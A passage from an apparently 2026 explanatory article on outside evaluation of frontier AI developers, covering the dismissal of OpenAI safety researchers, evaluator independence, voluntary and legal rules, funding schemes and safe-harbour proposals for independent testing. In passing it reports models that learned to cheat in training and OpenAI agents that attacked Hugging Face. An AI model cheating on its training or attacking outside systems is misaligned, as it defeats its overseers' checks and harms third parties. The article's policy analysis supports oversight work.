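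Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned colleagues that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside groups, but she did not say that OpenAI had given her the same reason it gave Balesni.

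OpenAI has consistently denied that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The company has not said publicly what else they did.

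The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. Both accounts suggest that contact with evaluators contributed to at least some of the dismissals, but they differ over whether that contact broke legitimate rules. An employer can have good reason to punish someone for sending trade secrets to an outsider, and may not want to describe those secrets in public. It could also use a vague confidentiality rule to remove a critic. A written list of what staff may share with evaluators, agreed before the work begins, would make it easier to tell these cases apart.

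The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever account is true. Balesni said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that former colleagues feared someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside organisations. He is a party to the dispute, so his statement is weak evidence of how common that fear is. OpenAI said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors, and it signed with METR the following month, although Balesni had worried that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end that relationship.

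### Trade secrets and the choice of evaluator

The companies have real secrets to protect. Embedded evaluators may learn how a developer trains its models and then go to work for a competitor, or accidentally leak what they learned. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR has had two security incidents in 2026. It reported in an update listed among its August posts that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information.

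Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer could prevent an evaluator from copying files, but an interview with the observer present would not be private. The ban on working for two developers would be easier to accept if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations. A ban on organisations would have stopped METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, and few other evaluators could replace it.

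Trade secrets can also be evidence of danger. Details of how a developer rewards its models in training could help a rival, but could also explain why the models learned to cheat. An evaluator might be able to publish the finding without revealing the exact method, but the parties will sometimes disagree about how much detail readers need. The companies also have financial reasons to be cautious, since they are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more and may soon sell shares to the public. Investors could react badly to a leaked secret or to an honest finding about safety, so the same incentive can lead a company to guard against both theft and criticism.

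Critics object that the companies choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that control over access gives developers leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI in many cases also approves each team's members and chooses which staff they can meet.

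METR and Apollo both have a record of publishing findings that developers might dislike, so developers have not simply picked friendly evaluators. But a developer can decline to renew an agreement without saying why, and other evaluators will notice. In Gujarat's reformed system, by contrast, factories could neither choose their auditors nor refuse to work with them again. The same difference weakens Anthropic's comparison with examiners who work inside large banks, because a bank can neither choose nor dismiss its examiners.

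### What the rules require

Public rules could take some of these decisions away from the companies, but the White House accord of 29 September does little to change who makes them. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies will monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews, so each company can decide what access to give them.

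A company could therefore satisfy the accord by hiring a firm to run a narrow test. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, and they may well do so even though they fall short of Altman's promise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the settings in which evaluators test a model.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommends 20 business days for most model evaluations. Transluce's six weeks (about 30 business days) and Apollo's four months (more than 80) both exceed that. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that a developer that has signed the Code should generally bring in qualified outside evaluators for its riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched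 for suitable evaluators and found none. The developer still chooses the evaluators.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed independence through evaluators' legal status. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A public register can exclude unqualified or dishonest auditors, but a developer can still choose the most lenient registered auditor unless someone else assigns one.

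Governments can also obtain evidence through the courts. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, but a court can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. None of the evaluators has these powers. Lawsuits are slow, however, and usually begin only after something has gone wrong.

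### Who should pay

CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks the evaluators need a viable business model. METR can raise money elsewhere, but smaller organisations may not be able to. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many are vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. They also point to subtler ties, such as shares in an AI company that its former employees cannot yet sell.

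Koivula and Tlaie draw on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Insuring the boilers gave the association a reason to inspect them thoroughly, because it might have to pay for an accident caused by a fault its inspectors had missed. AI evaluators do not normally pay for the faults they miss, and it would be difficult to insure against a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

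Developers could instead pay into a common fund run by someone else, who would assign the evaluators' work and pay for it. A developer that provides 60 per cent of an evaluator's income can take that money away by ending the contract. If five developers contributed equally to a fund, a dissatisfied one could withdraw at most a fifth of the money. If the law made contributions compulsory, it could not withdraw any.

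The fund's managers would have to be independent of the developers, or the developers could collectively favour lenient evaluators. Gujarat's reform included a central pool, but the experiment could not isolate the pool's effect. A fund would also leave developers in control of access. Concern about that control influenced even the Hugging Face report, which was written without payment.

### Researchers without permission

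Some researchers want to evaluate AI models without needing the developer's permission. In March 2024 more than 200 of them signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" for independent AI evaluation. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* explains that the terms of service of popular models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, often prohibited research into their vulnerabilities. Companies could suspend a researcher's account, often with no formal way to appeal, or even sue. Researchers who depended on the same account for other work had another reason to avoid the risk.

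The letter's signatories wanted companies to protect people who test their models in good faith from legal action and from losing their accounts. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that they also asked for direct channels for reporting flaws. Without such a channel, a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may have to publicise it on social media to get the company's attention.

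Companies have a legitimate reason for the rules, because a researcher trying to obtain instructions for a weapon sends much the same requests as a criminal. A safe harbour could require researchers to report what they find promptly and keep dangerous details private, but a criminal can claim to be a researcher until a report is due. Registering researchers in advance would help identify them, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies. If the developer decided, it would again be choosing its own evaluators.

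A safe harbour would mainly protect tests of models that the public can already use. It would not give researchers unreleased models, training records or private conversations with staff, so they could not have investigated why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. However, researchers could publish unwelcome results without the developer's approval and, unlike an embedded team, would not risk losing inside access.
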